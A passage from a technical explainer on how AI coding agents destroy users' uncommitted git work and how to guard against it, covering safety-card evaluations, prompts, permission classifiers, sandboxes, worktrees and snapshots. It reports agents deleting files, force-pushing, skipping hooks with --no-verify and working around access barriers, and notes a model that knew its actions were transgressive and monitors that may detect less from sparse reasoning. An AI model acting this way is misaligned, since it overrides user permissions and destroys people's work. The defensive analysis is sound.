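*Claude Code*, a page of notes on that card, describes the resampling. Anthropic took internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as running a forceful git operation, deleting files or killing jobs without permission. It cut each session off just before the destructive action, then had Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.6 continue from there. Another model judged whether the new action was destructive. In the run with Ines's paragraph, the cut would come after the agent had seen `README.md` in the diff and before it ran `git restore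 README.md`.

The source of the sessions can bias a test like this. Opus 4.6 went wrong in every session recorded from it, so a different model should look better on those sessions even if it is no safer overall. Sessions recorded from Mythos Preview have the opposite bias. Anthropic used both kinds, and *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same set of notes, reports that Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on each. The two results together are better evidence of a real difference than either alone.

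The method examines only the last decision, so an agent gets no credit if it would have committed Ines's work an hour earlier or never created the mess it has to clean up. The failure rates will also be much higher than in everyday work, because every session had already led one model to destroy something.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior* also gives results for what it calls a destructive production evaluation. Mythos Preview failed in 0.8% of cases, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for the still older Opus 4.5. The drop is steep, but the figures come from a secondary summary, and the evaluation's name suggests that it covers live services, where the risks differ from those to uncommitted edits. The same notes report that Mythos Preview still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake. An agent could easily mistake a stray paragraph in a `README.md` for a low-stakes case.

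The improvement did not continue steadily. Anthropic rates the later Mythos 5's overall behaviour slightly below Mythos Preview's, and says the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic also concludes from its analysis of the model's internal workings that Mythos 5 is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them. If this also holds for git commands, teaching a model to recognise a user's edits would prevent only some of the losses, because in other cases the model would already know it was overstepping.

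### From test scores to ordinary use

OpenAI puts conflicting edits into the test on purpose, but in many real sessions nobody else changes the files while the agent works, so Sol's 17% doesn't mean that Ines would lose work in one session out of six. If such a conflict arose in one session in fifty and the agent then overwrote the user's edits 17% of the time, it would destroy work in about one session in 300. Nobody can work out the true rate from the test, because the one in fifty is invented and the 17% comes from edits chosen to cause trouble.

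Accidents also happen in ordinary use that a test about conflicting edits doesn't cover. The Decoder, a news site, reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases while running with full access and no sandbox. The model had tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that stores the home directory's location, to a temporary folder, and wiped the home directory by mistake. These weren't git commands, but wiping the home directory would also delete any repository kept there, including the `.git` folder that holds its reflog and stashes.

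The model safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lacks the section on accidental data destruction that previous cards included. One of the closest figures in the card comes from the browser and office tasks mentioned earlier, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of tests and Astra in none. With OpenAI's written confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user first, neither model took any destructive actions.

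OpenAI also tested whether models try to get around barriers, which is relevant to agents that force their way past git's refusals. The test placed models in work tasks just after they had met a barrier, such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra wasn't trained on it. A similar improvement is plausible when git refuses to switch branches or remove a worktree, but this test doesn't measure that.

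The figures closest to ordinary coding come from the kind of simulation OpenAI had earlier used to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. Across 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff, OpenAI's monitor flagged behaviour of severity 3 or higher in 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, had 42 such flags in 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

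These rates are low partly because the tasks weren't chosen to cause trouble. The rates also cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't measure how often agents lose a user's edits. The four examples OpenAI prints from Astra's flagged turns concern credentials, access controls, a deployment safeguard and excessive permissions, and none involves deleted work.

The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. In the "Destructive Actions" monitoring tests, that difference remained even when both models' reasoning was equally long. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect poorer detection. However, monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol across the whole set of monitoring tests, and a command such as `git clean -fdx` is visible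 in the session record however little the model writes about it.

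## Do written instructions and command checks stop them?

Written instructions stop most models from running a forbidden git command most of the time. Checks outside the model catch many of the forbidden commands that models try to run anyway. Neither is reliable enough to protect work that has no other copy.

### What Codex's prompt asks of the model

A session usually starts with a system prompt, text that the harness gives the model before the user's first message. In the system prompt for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI (2025) warns the model that the working tree may already contain changes. OpenAI tells it not to revert changes it didn't make unless the user explicitly asks, and not to amend a commit or run a destructive command such as `git reset --hard` or `git checkout --` unless the user requests or approves it.

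The agent should read the user's changes and work with them if they are in a file it recently edited, and ignore them if they are in unrelated files. But if unexpected changes appear while it is working, it should "STOP IMMEDIATELY and ask the user how they would like to proceed". When Ines adds a paragraph to `README.md` while the agent edits `tides.py`, the agent has one instruction to carry on and another to stop, though following either would save her paragraph.

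The prompt contains a more serious tension between its ban on destructive commands and an instruction to persist. When Codex's approval setting is `never`, the model may not ask for approval to run commands, and OpenAI tells it to "persist and work around constraints to solve the task". The ban still applies, since nobody has approved the destructive commands, but OpenAI later warned that prompting a model to persist can make overreach worse.

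### Adding rules for one project

OpenAI can't know which files in Ines's folder are irreplaceable. She can add that in a project instruction file, which is `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code and `AGENTS.md` for many other harnesses. Hers might read:

```
- I edit files in this folder while you work. Treat any change
  you didn't make as mine.
- settings.env exists only on this machine. Never delete or move it.
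- To drop a commit, use git reset --keep. To leave a file out of
  a commit, use git restore --staged.
- If git rejects a command, show me the message before you use force.
```

The third rule bans a dangerous command and gives the agent a safe one to use instead. It might have saved the bibliography entries that a Cursor agent deleted.

Agents follow instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` fairly well when nothing contradicts them. In *OCTOBENCH*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 217 coding tasks and checked their behaviour against a list of yes-or-no requirements. In the two harnesses that read `AGENTS.md`, the models met between 89% and 99% of the requirements from those files. However, each task had about 33 requirements from all sources, and the models met all of them in only 10% to 28% of tasks. Most models did worse as sessions grew longer. The models tested date from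 late 2025, so current ones may do better.

A single lapse is enough to lose a file, and xinbenlv's written rules didn't prevent a force-push.

### When the user asks for a forbidden reset

Ding and colleagues also wrote 32 tasks in which two sources of instructions conflict. In one kind, the system prompt forbade `git reset --hard` under any circumstances, and the user asked the agent to run `git reset --hard HEAD~3` to undo the last three commits.

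Six of the eight models never ran the banned command. Doubao-Seed-1.8 obeyed the ban in 25% of cases and ChatGLM-4.6 in none. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the six, checked the state of the repository, explained that it couldn't run the command, and offered alternatives, including a soft reset and `git revert`.

In the printed example, Doubao-Seed-1.8 acted less recklessly than it first appears, because it ran `git stash` before the reset, so the user could have recovered both the edits to tracked files and the three commits. But it then recommended, without being asked, `git clean -fd`, which would have permanently deleted any new files.

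Each percentage rests on few runs because the 32 tasks are split among several kinds of conflict. The models followed the user over a project file in 67% to 96% of cases, and the system prompt over a project file in 61% to 94%. A ban in `AGENTS.md` is therefore probably weaker than the same ban in the system prompt, although Ding and colleagues tested the git ban only in the system prompt.

### Whose instruction should win?

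Ding and colleagues measured which instruction models follow but took no position on which they should follow. In the git case, there is a good argument for following the user's instruction, because the user owns the work and named the exact command. OpenAI's prompt for Codex likewise lifts the ban once the user has asked.

The argument for the ban is that a user can name a command without thinking of everything it will do. Someone who asks to undo three commits has agreed to lose the changes in those commits, but may have forgotten about a paragraph written since. The user's consent also isn't enough if the folder holds a colleague's edits, or if the ban comes from an employer who owns the code.

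The agent can often avoid the choice by running `git status`, telling Ines which files have uncommitted changes, and offering `git reset --keep HEAD~3` instead. If she has seen the list and still wants the hard reset, she is entitled to discard the work. If the system prompt allows no exceptions, the agent should refuse and give her the command to type herself. Refusing by mistake does less harm than deleting her work by mistake, because typing the command takes a few seconds and rewriting a lost paragraph could take an afternoon.

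### Asking the user before each command

The simplest check outside the model is an approval prompt. The harness shows the user a command and runs it only if the user agrees. This works only if users read the commands they approve, and Gaubert, who lost 29 worktrees, had stopped reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The announcement also describes a more telling experiment, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

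Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, which may not have included any git commands. People might approve a command such as `git restore Biblio/ref.bib` even more readily, since it looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what it does.

An update can also remove a confirmation prompt that a user relies on. In *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation*, a Cursor user says that version 2.5 dropped a setting that made the agent ask before a commit, reset, restore or checkout. The agent then ran `git reset` and `git checkout` without asking, although neither was on the user's list of allowed commands.

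### Rules that match a command's text

Users can also decide in advance which commands to allow, which to block and which to be asked about. In Claude Code, Ines could put this in her settings:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(git clean:*)", "Bash(git stash drop:*)"],
    "ask":  ["Bash(git reset:*)", "Bash(git restore:*)",
             "Bash(git checkout:*)"]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, and `:*` stands for any arguments. According to Anthropic, deny rules apply in every permission mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. They also stay in force after compaction, which may remove a request typed into the conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who wants a hard guarantee.

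Git's commands make it hard to choose how broad a rule should be. The rule for `git clean` also blocks its harmless dry run, and the one for `git checkout` triggers a prompt on ordinary branch switches. Narrower rules interrupt less but miss more. All of these rules compare text, while the damage depends on what a command does when it runs and what is in the folder at that moment. No list can cover every command with the same effect; a rule against `git push`, for example, would have missed the script at Karakun. Text rules are a good defence against an agent's habits, but they can't rule out a loss.

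A program can do better by analysing a command's structure. *CARE (2026)* converts each shell command to a standard form, checks its syntax, meaning and file paths, and passes only the unclear cases to a language model. CARE takes 2.32 milliseconds on average and wrongly flags 0.91% of harmless commands. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful commands caught with the share of alarms that were correct, is 85.64%. The test set is described as "balanced". If that means half the commands were harmful, CARE caught about 76% of them. These figures cover harmful shell commands in general, not just git commands.

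### Auto mode in Claude Code

Users sometimes want a hard reset, and the command alone can't show whether they do, so the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, also reads what the user asked for. In version 2.1.183, Anthropic made auto mode block `git reset --hard`, `git checkout -- .`, `git clean -fd` and `git stash drop` when the user hadn't asked to discard local work. It also blocked amending a commit that the agent hadn't made in that session. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026) covered the release on 19 June. Anthropic's current list adds `git restore .` and `git stash clear`, and also includes force-pushes.

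Suppose Ines writes "undo the last commit" and the agent proposes `git reset --hard HEAD~1`. The check then works like this:

1. Claude Code applies her allow, ask and deny rules. If none of them matches, it goes on.
2. It runs `git status` and passes the result to the classifier, which learns that there are staged, modified and untracked files.
3. The classifier also reads Ines's messages, her `CLAUDE.md` and the agent's earlier commands. She asked to undo a commit and said nothing about discarding her edits, so it should block the reset.
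4. The agent receives the reason and looks for another way, such as `git reset --keep HEAD~1`.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking Ines.

The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic found that they could lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive the agent's command output either, because an attacker could have planted instructions there. Without the separate `git status` check, it would have no direct evidence of whether a reset would destroy anything.

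Ines can lift a block by giving permission, but she has to name the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. Permission normally covers one action.

Auto mode leaves some of her work less protected. File edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, on the grounds that people can review them with version control. Git can show changes to committed text, but it has no earlier copy of her new paragraph if the agent's editing tool overwrites it. The `git status` check, as Anthropic describes it, doesn't cover ignored files such as `settings.env`, although a broader rule against destroying files that existed before the session may protect them. By default, auto mode also allows ordinary pushes to `main`, the kind that emptied two branches at Karakun.

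### Approval fatigue against missed commands

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, for example by taking "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push.

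These figures predate the git rule, so they don't show how well auto mode now handles a hard reset. They also depend on how clear the user's requests are. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it let most of the overreaching actions through.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 commands would destroy something the user wants to keep (an invented figure). A user who catches dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did would stop one or two of the ten. Auto mode would stop about eight, but would also block about 40 harmless commands. Five out of six blocks would therefore be false alarms, but a false alarm usually only makes the agent retry, whereas each approval prompt takes some of the user's attention.

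Auto mode is therefore an improvement for people who approve prompts by reflex, though Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Ask rules still force a prompt in auto mode, so the two methods can be combined. Ines could keep her ask rules for the few git commands that can discard work and leave the rest to the classifier, which would make prompts rare enough for her to read.

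### Telling a classifier where the line is

A decision model answers each question with a probability instead of text, which makes it fast enough to check every action. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports tests of 22 such models, using 28 rules and 2,643 synthetic tool calls, such as shell commands and file edits. One rule covers discarding uncommitted changes or stashes "with a hard reset, checkout, restore, clean or stash drop".

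That definition is too loose to apply consistently. Read literally, it includes the harmless `git restore --staged`. So Beno tested a longer version of each rule with examples and counterexamples. For the git rule, `git clean -fd` counts as discarding work, but `git clean -n`, `git reset --soft` and a plain branch switch don't.

The longer rules helped nearly every model. With them, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 98.2% of rule matches across the 23 main rules, up from 89.3%. It interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions (4.8%), down from 77 (30.6%). On 320 cases from new scenarios, it detected 95.6% of rule matches, up from 84.6%.

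Needless interruptions were common at first because each action had to pass 23 rules. With the short definitions, Jev's false-positive rate was 2.49% per rule. If the errors were independent, the share of harmless actions interrupted would be

1 − (1 − 0.0249)²³ ≈ 44%.

The measured share was lower, probably because false alarms often fell on the same actions. Even so, a false-alarm rate that looks small for one rule becomes a nuisance when a user turns on many rules.

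These results warrant caution. Beno's company, Agent Approve, is bringing such a gate to market and chose Jev 1.14 for it. AI models wrote and labelled the data, and before the tests a person reviewed only the development cases, not the ones that produced these scores. Models also wrote the examples, using the same rulebook as the labels, so part of the gain may come from telling Jev how the labeller had interpreted each rule. Beno acknowledges that some misses under the short definitions may be defensible narrower readings.

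The paper gives no separate recall for the git rule, and it is hard to infer one from the combined score because only 36 of the 1,610 rule matches in the main test concerned discarded changes. With the longer rules, Jev missed about 29 matches. It is very unlikely that all of them were git cases, but the combined score doesn't rule that out, and Jev would then have caught only about 7 of the 36.

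Unlike auto mode, Beno's decision model considers only what an action does, not whether the user consented to it. A separate policy then blocks the action, allows it or prompts the user. This design avoids misreading consent, which caused most of auto mode's misses, but under the default setting it would also block a hard reset that Ines had asked for.

### Git's own hooks

Git can run a user's scripts, called hooks, at certain points during a command. Several hooks can stop a command, but none runs early enough to prevent one from discarding uncommitted work.

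| Hook | When git runs it | Can it stop the command? |
|---|---|---|
| `pre-commit` | before creating a commit | yes |
| `pre-rebase` | before a rebase | yes |
| `pre-push` | before sending commits to a remote | yes |
| `reference-transaction` | when a branch or other reference is about to move | yes |
| `post-checkout` | after a checkout or switch has updated the files | no |
| `post-rewrite` | after an amend or rebase has replaced commits | no |

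Git has no `pre-reset` hook, although some online advice recommends writing one. Git silently ignores a script with that name, so Ines could install one and believe her edits were safe. Git also has no hook that runs before `git restore` or `git clean`. The `reference-transaction` hook can stop a reset from moving a branch, but by then `git reset --hard` has already overwritten the files.

A `pre-push` hook is more useful because it can stop a push that would remove commits. For each branch, git passes the script the server's current commit and the one that would replace it, and the script can reject the push if the new commit's history doesn't include the old one. But `--no-verify`, which the agent in xinbenlv's report used, skips this hook. Git also doesn't copy hooks when someone clones a repository, so a rule that has to hold for everyone should be enforced on the server.

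Claude Code has its own hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs before or after the agent's tool calls. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before the call, so it can do what people want from `pre-reset`. It can look for `git reset --hard` in the command, run `git status --porcelain`, and block the reset if there are uncommitted changes. Like the deny rules, the hook depends on recognising the command's text, and it doesn't run when Ines types the reset in her own terminal.

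## How can uncommitted work be kept out of an agent's reach?

A developer can save uncommitted work somewhere the agent's commands don't delete it, or give the agent a different folder to work in. Both are more dependable than giving the agent instructions or checking its commands, because nobody has to recognise a dangerous command before it runs. The methods differ in which files they cover, how old the saved copy is, and how much extra work they cause.

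### Committing before the agent starts

The cheapest protection is a commit just before the session:

```
$ git add -A
$ git commit -m "WIP: before agent session"
```

This commit saves the rounding fix, the new paragraph and `test_tides.py`, so a plain `git reset --hard` removes none of them. If the agent resets to an earlier commit, the reflog still lists this one. `git add -A` skips `settings.env` because it is an ignored file. Forcing it into the commit would put the password in the project's history, so Ines should copy that file to a folder outside the project.

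A commit protects only work that existed when the user made it. In *First class support for temporary changes*, a Cursor user advises starting every chat with no uncommitted changes and committing after every step. Good times to commit are when the tests pass and before any request that involves git. Frequent commits also make `git diff` more useful, because it shows only what has changed since the last commit.

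Ines may not want to disturb her staged and unstaged edits. In that case she can save a copy of them under a branch name:

```
$ git branch before-agent $(git stash create)
```

The branch name stops garbage collection from deleting the copy, and `git stash apply --index before-agent` restores the edits. The copy leaves out untracked files, so she would need to run `git add test_tides.py` before making the copy.

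The extra commits are easy to tidy up afterwards. If the session left four of them on top of commit C, these commands combine them into one:

```
$ git reset --soft c5e91ab
$ git commit -m "Correct rounding, accept lower-case names"
```

To make several commits instead, she can run `git restore --staged .` after the reset and then add the files in groups. She should do this before pushing, to avoid a force-push. In *Using Git with coding agents*, Willison leaves this kind of work to the agent because, he writes, "everything in git can always be undone", but this is true only of work that git has already saved.

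### A linked worktree for the agent

Commits don't protect what Ines types while the agent is working. A linked worktree does, because it gives the agent its own folder:

```
$ git worktree add -b lower-case ../tides-agent main
```

This creates the folder `tides-agent` and checks out a new branch there, starting from `main`. According to Git's worktree manual (2025), each worktree has its own HEAD and staging area. If the agent runs `git reset --hard` or `git clean -fdx` in `tides-agent`, it removes files only from that folder. But the agent won't have Ines's rounding fix until she commits it and the agent merges it.

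The worktrees share almost everything else, including branches, stashes and the store of saved objects. Some commands in the agent's folder can therefore still destroy Ines's work:

- `git stash drop` deletes the newest stash entry, even if Ines made it in her own folder.
- `git filter-repo --force` rewrites `harbours` as well as the agent's branch.
- `git gc --prune=now` deletes dropped stashes and old staged versions that Ines might have wanted to recover.

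Worktrees containing unfinished work need protection too. `git worktree remove` can't remove the main worktree, so Ines is safer working there and putting the agent in the linked one. If she also works in linked worktrees, she can lock them with `git worktree lock`, and git will then require `--force` twice to remove them. Gaubert's agent used the flag only once per removal in the loop that deleted his 29 worktrees, so locks would have stopped it.

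Claude Code can create the worktree with `claude --worktree lower-case`. According to Anthropic, the new branch starts from the server's default branch by default, so the agent doesn't get commit C. Setting `worktree.baseRef` to `"head"` includes unpushed commits but not uncommitted edits. If Ines lists `settings.env` in a file called `.worktreeinclude`, Claude Code gives the agent a copy and leaves the original alone. Subagents can also overwrite each other's edits, as they did in Prejsnar's project. The setting `isolation: worktree` gives each subagent its own folder.

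During such a session, Claude Code blocks edits to files in the main checkout and commands that run there or point git there, for example with `git -C`. It doesn't track which files an ordinary shell command writes, so `cp` could still overwrite Ines's `README.md`. The checks concern where git runs, so a `git stash drop` inside the worktree appears to pass them.

Permissions can also carry over from the agent's worktree. If Ines chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command there, Claude Code saves that approval for the whole repository, so an approval that was harmless in a disposable folder also applies in her own.

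### A separate clone, or a container with its own copy

A clone has its own branches, stashes and reflog, so a dropped stash or a history rewrite in the clone leaves Ines's repository alone. She can make one from the parent folder:

```
$ git clone tides tides-agent
$ git -C tides-agent remote set-url --push origin disabled
```

The second command sets the clone's push address to a meaningless word, so `git push origin` fails but the agent can still fetch Ines's new commits. Without it, a force-push from the clone could replace her `main` branch while she works on `harbours`, because the remote named `origin` is her own folder. When the agent has finished, Ines runs `git fetch ../tides-agent lower-case` in her folder and merges the result.

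A clone takes more disk space than a worktree and needs a fetch whenever the two sides exchange commits. Like a worktree, it protects uncommitted work only if the agent stays in its folder. An agent with ordinary access to the machine can still run `cd ../tides` and reset the wrong repository.

A container can remove that possibility. It gives programs their own view of the file system, so if its copy of the project came from the server, the agent cannot see Ines's folder. Codex's cloud version works this way, in a container that OpenAI describes as "effectively its own computer". Local development containers often mount the project folder from the host instead, so the container and the host share the same files. A hard reset inside such a container immediately deletes Ines's edits.

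Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares isolation methods, from limits on single commands to a separate virtual machine. The safety of uncommitted edits depends less on how strong the isolation is than on whether Ines's folder is inside the sandbox with the agent.

### What a sandbox leaves exposed

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the agent's commands. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits also apply to programs the agent starts, such as git. Sandboxes usually let commands write only inside the project folder. This protects Ines's photographs and her other projects, but not her paragraph in `README.md`, because the agent needs to edit files in the same folder. The Cursor agent was running in a sandbox when it deleted the bibliography entries.

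Turning on a sandbox can remove a confirmation prompt. Claude Code has an auto-allow mode that runs sandboxed commands without asking. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that deny rules still apply in this mode, but ask rules apply only to commands that can't run in the sandbox. `git reset --hard` can run in the sandbox, so Ines's ask rule for it would no longer prompt her. She could change it to a deny rule or choose the sandbox's regular permissions mode.

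Limits on network access protect the server better. Without a connection, `git push --force` fails, and so do harmless fetches and pulls. Codex turns the network off by default. Claude Code asks for permission the first time a command needs a new domain, but once Ines has allowed the server's domain for a fetch, the sandbox has no separate rule against a force-push to it.

### Making the `.git` folder read-only

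Codex's default sandbox also makes the `.git` folder read-only while leaving the rest of the project writable, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This protection extends to the git directory that a linked worktree's `.git` file points to.

OpenAI doesn't list the git commands that this stops, but they follow from where each command writes. Before git changes tracked files in a reset, restore or checkout, it creates a lock file in `.git`. If it can't, it stops with the files untouched:

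```
$ git reset --hard
fatal: Unable to create '/home/ines/tides/.git/index.lock': Read-only file system
```

Commands that don't need to write to `.git` first can still do damage:

| Command | Effect when `.git` is read-only |
|---|---|
| `git reset --hard`, `git restore`, `git checkout -f` | fails before changing any file |
| `git stash`, `git stash drop`, `git branch -D`, `git rebase` | fails |
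| `git clean -fdx` | deletes untracked and ignored files as usual |
| `git show HEAD:README.md > README.md` | replaces the file with the committed version |
| `git worktree remove --force` | deletes the worktree's files if they are in a writable folder |
| `git push --force` | replaces the remote history if the network is on |

The last two commands may report an error when they try to update git's local records, but by then the uncommitted work is already lost. An agent can also overwrite a file with its editing tool.

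Because `git add` and `git commit` also write to `.git`, the restriction prevents the agent from making the commits that would protect its work and Ines's unless it asks for approval. *Safer local Git autonomy for sandboxed Codex without broad .git write access* reports that this pushed users towards running git by hand, approving commands repeatedly or granting broader permissions. Its solution is a tool that gives Codex only a few git operations, such as viewing the status and committing named files. Ines can also keep the restriction in place by making the commits herself. If she instead lets Codex run a command outside the sandbox, the restriction no longer applies to that command.

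Codex's newer permission profiles, still in beta, can protect individual files that git doesn't cover:

```
default_permissions = "tides"

[permissions.tides]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.tides.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"settings.env" = "read"
```

With `read` access, the tide program can load the password, but sandboxed commands can't change or delete the file, so `git clean -fdx` would fail to remove it. OpenAI's *Permissions* recommends extending the built-in `:workspace` profile because a custom profile then keeps the standard protections, including read-only `.git`. In Claude Code, Ines could aim for a similar result by adding `./.git` and `./settings.env` to the sandbox's `denyWrite` list.

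OpenAI suggests running Codex with full access inside a container when the container can't support the Codex sandbox. Full access also turns off the `.git` protection, so if the container mounts Ines's folder, her tracked edits are more exposed than under Codex's defaults.

### Checkpoints in the harness

Claude Code saves a checkpoint for every prompt, and `/rewind` restores it. Anthropic says these checkpoints track edits made with Claude's file tools but not changes made by shell commands. If the agent has never edited `README.md` and runs `git restore README.md`, the checkpoints normally contain no copy of Ines's paragraph.

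Checkpoints usually omit subagents' edits too, except edits by certain skills (packaged instructions for a task) that run in the foreground. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved a snapshot.

A checkpoint may contain Ines's work if she and the agent edited the same file. If she corrected the rounding in `tides.py` before the agent first changed that file, the saved version should include her correction. But if she then adds a comment and rewinds to that version, she will probably lose the comment. She should copy the current file elsewhere before rewinding.

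Cursor's checkpoints are similar. Cursor stores them on the user's machine and says they track the agent's changes but not manual edits. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3* says they work the same way in that version, which creates one for each prompt in which the agent changes code. They survive a restart, but deleting the chat deletes them, according to an answer in *Checkpoint storage question*.

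Restoring Cursor checkpoints can go wrong. The user who recommends frequent commits says that Cursor sometimes restores only some of the changes, especially after manual edits, and that checkpoints are unreliable "50% of the time", though that figure is one person's impression. *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history* (2025) describes a restore that the user couldn't reverse, despite an assurance in Cursor's dialog that they could. The report concerns version 1.4.5, so current versions may behave differently.

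Other harnesses copy more of the project. Tabnine saves the complete state of the project's files to a second git repository before a tool call. Kilo also uses a separate repository by default and stores it outside the project. IBM's *Checkpoints* describes copies made when a task begins and before file modifications. A full copy includes Ines's edits even to files the agent hasn't touched, but it may omit ignored files, which git skips by default. If a harness doesn't treat `git reset --hard` as a file modification, it might have only the copy from the start of the task.

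OpenAI's pages on Codex approvals and permissions describe limits on what commands can write. These limits may prevent a loss, but they don't provide an earlier version of a file to restore.

### Jujutsu

Jujutsu (`jj`) is a version control tool that can work on top of an existing git repository. It has no staging area and treats the working tree as a commit. Almost every `jj` command begins by saving the current files to that commit, including new ones. By default, it leaves out ignored files and new files larger than 1 MiB.

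This changes what a destructive command does. If the agent runs `jj restore` to discard Ines's paragraph, Jujutsu first saves the version with the paragraph and then removes it from the file. It also records each step in an operation log, and `jj undo` reverses the latest operation. To recover files after several more steps, Ines can look through earlier versions of the working-tree commit:

```
$ jj evolog -p
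$ jj restore --from 3fa91c7e README.md
```

Jujutsu protects uncommitted work less well if the agent uses git in the same folder, because `git reset --hard` doesn't make Jujutsu save first. Ines can then recover only what Jujutsu saved when somebody last ran a `jj` command. To save more often, she could run `jj status` every few minutes from a timer, or set up Jujutsu to save whenever Watchman, a program that monitors files, detects a change.

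The main drawback is having to learn a second tool and get the agent to use it. Models are trained on far more git than Jujutsu, so an agent may go back to using git. Ines also still needs her usual backups, because deleting the project folder deletes Jujutsu's records too.

### Snapshots taken by the file system

Some file systems can preserve the state of a whole volume at one moment. ZFS and Btrfs do this on Linux, and APFS does it on Macs. A snapshot takes little space at first because it shares unchanged data with the current files. On ZFS, Ines could run:

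```
$ sudo zfs snapshot tank/home@before-agent
```

If her project is on that volume, the snapshot contains the whole project, including `settings.env` and the `.git` folder, so she could recover even if `filter-repo` had also rewritten the backup branch. Time Machine on a Mac normally takes local snapshots every hour and keeps them for about a day. Running `tmutil localsnapshot` takes one immediately.

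An agent without administrator rights usually can't delete a snapshot. A snapshot doesn't include anything Ines wrote after it was taken, and it is usually on the same disk as the project, so it doesn't protect her against disk failure. To recover files, she should copy the ones she needs out of the snapshot, because rolling back the whole volume would also undo unrelated work in other folders.

### Two hours of edits, then a reset and a clean

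Suppose Ines and the agent start work at 2:00 with everything committed except `settings.env`, which git ignores. Ines changes `README.md` and `tides.py`, creates `test_tides.py` at 2:15, and types a new password into `settings.env`. She saves all four files regularly but stages nothing. At 3:40 the agent uses its editing tool on `tides.py`. At 4:00 it runs `git reset --hard` and then `git clean -fd` in its own working folder, and no approval prompt or command check stops it.

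The table shows what Ines can still recover from each arrangement alone. A time means she can recover the version from that time.

| Arrangement | `README.md` | `tides.py` | `test_tides.py` | `settings.env` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit at 2:00 only | 2:00 | 2:00 | lost | intact |
| Commits every half hour, last at 3:30 | 3:30 | 3:30 | 3:30 | intact |
| Agent in a linked worktree or clone | intact | intact | intact | intact |
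| Container with its own copy | intact | intact | intact | intact |
| Container that mounts Ines's folder | 2:00 | 2:00 | lost | intact |
| Claude Code's default sandbox | 2:00 | 2:00 | lost | intact |
| Codex's default sandbox | intact | intact | lost | intact |
| Claude Code checkpoints | 2:00 | probably 3:40 | lost | intact |
| Full-project checkpoint at 3:55 | 3:55 | 3:55 | 3:55 | intact |
| Jujutsu, last `jj` command at 3:50 | 3:50 | 3:50 | 3:50 | intact |
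| File-system snapshot at 3:00 | 3:00 | 3:00 | 3:00 | intact |

The password file survives in every row, but `git clean -fdx` would delete it in the rows where the agent worked in Ines's folder. She could then recover the new password only from the file-system snapshot, and only if she had typed it before three o'clock.

In Codex's sandbox, if the agent runs `git reset --hard` and `git clean -fd` separately, the reset fails but the clean still deletes `test_tides.py`. If it joins them as `git reset --hard && git clean -fd`, the shell stops after the failed reset, so Ines keeps everything.

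When a person and an agent edit at the same time, a linked worktree is probably the best default. It protects all two hours of Ines's work no matter when she last saved a copy, and the main drawback is having to merge at the end. A clone is worth the extra trouble if she keeps work in stashes or the agent is going to rewrite history. Hourly file-system snapshots would also help if the agent left its folder and reset hers by mistake, although she could still lose up to an hour's work.

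## Which server settings protect shared history?

A separate worktree keeps the agent's commands away from Ines's unfinished edits, but the agent can usually still push from there. A force-push can remove other people's commits from the server, and nothing in Ines's folder looks wrong afterwards. The best protection is a server rule that blocks force-pushes, because it applies however the agent phrases its command. Some of these rules exempt administrators by default, though, and an agent on Ines's machine normally pushes as Ines, so the rule may not stop it if she is an administrator.

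### A force-push that removes a colleague's commit

Suppose Ines has pushed `harbours`, so the server's branch holds A, B and C. Somebody has also added a commit, E, to `main`. At 3:00 her agent fetches both branches. At 3:10 her colleague Marek pushes commit D, which adds a fourth harbour. The server now has this history:

```
A --- B --- E            main
       \
        C --- D          harbours
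```

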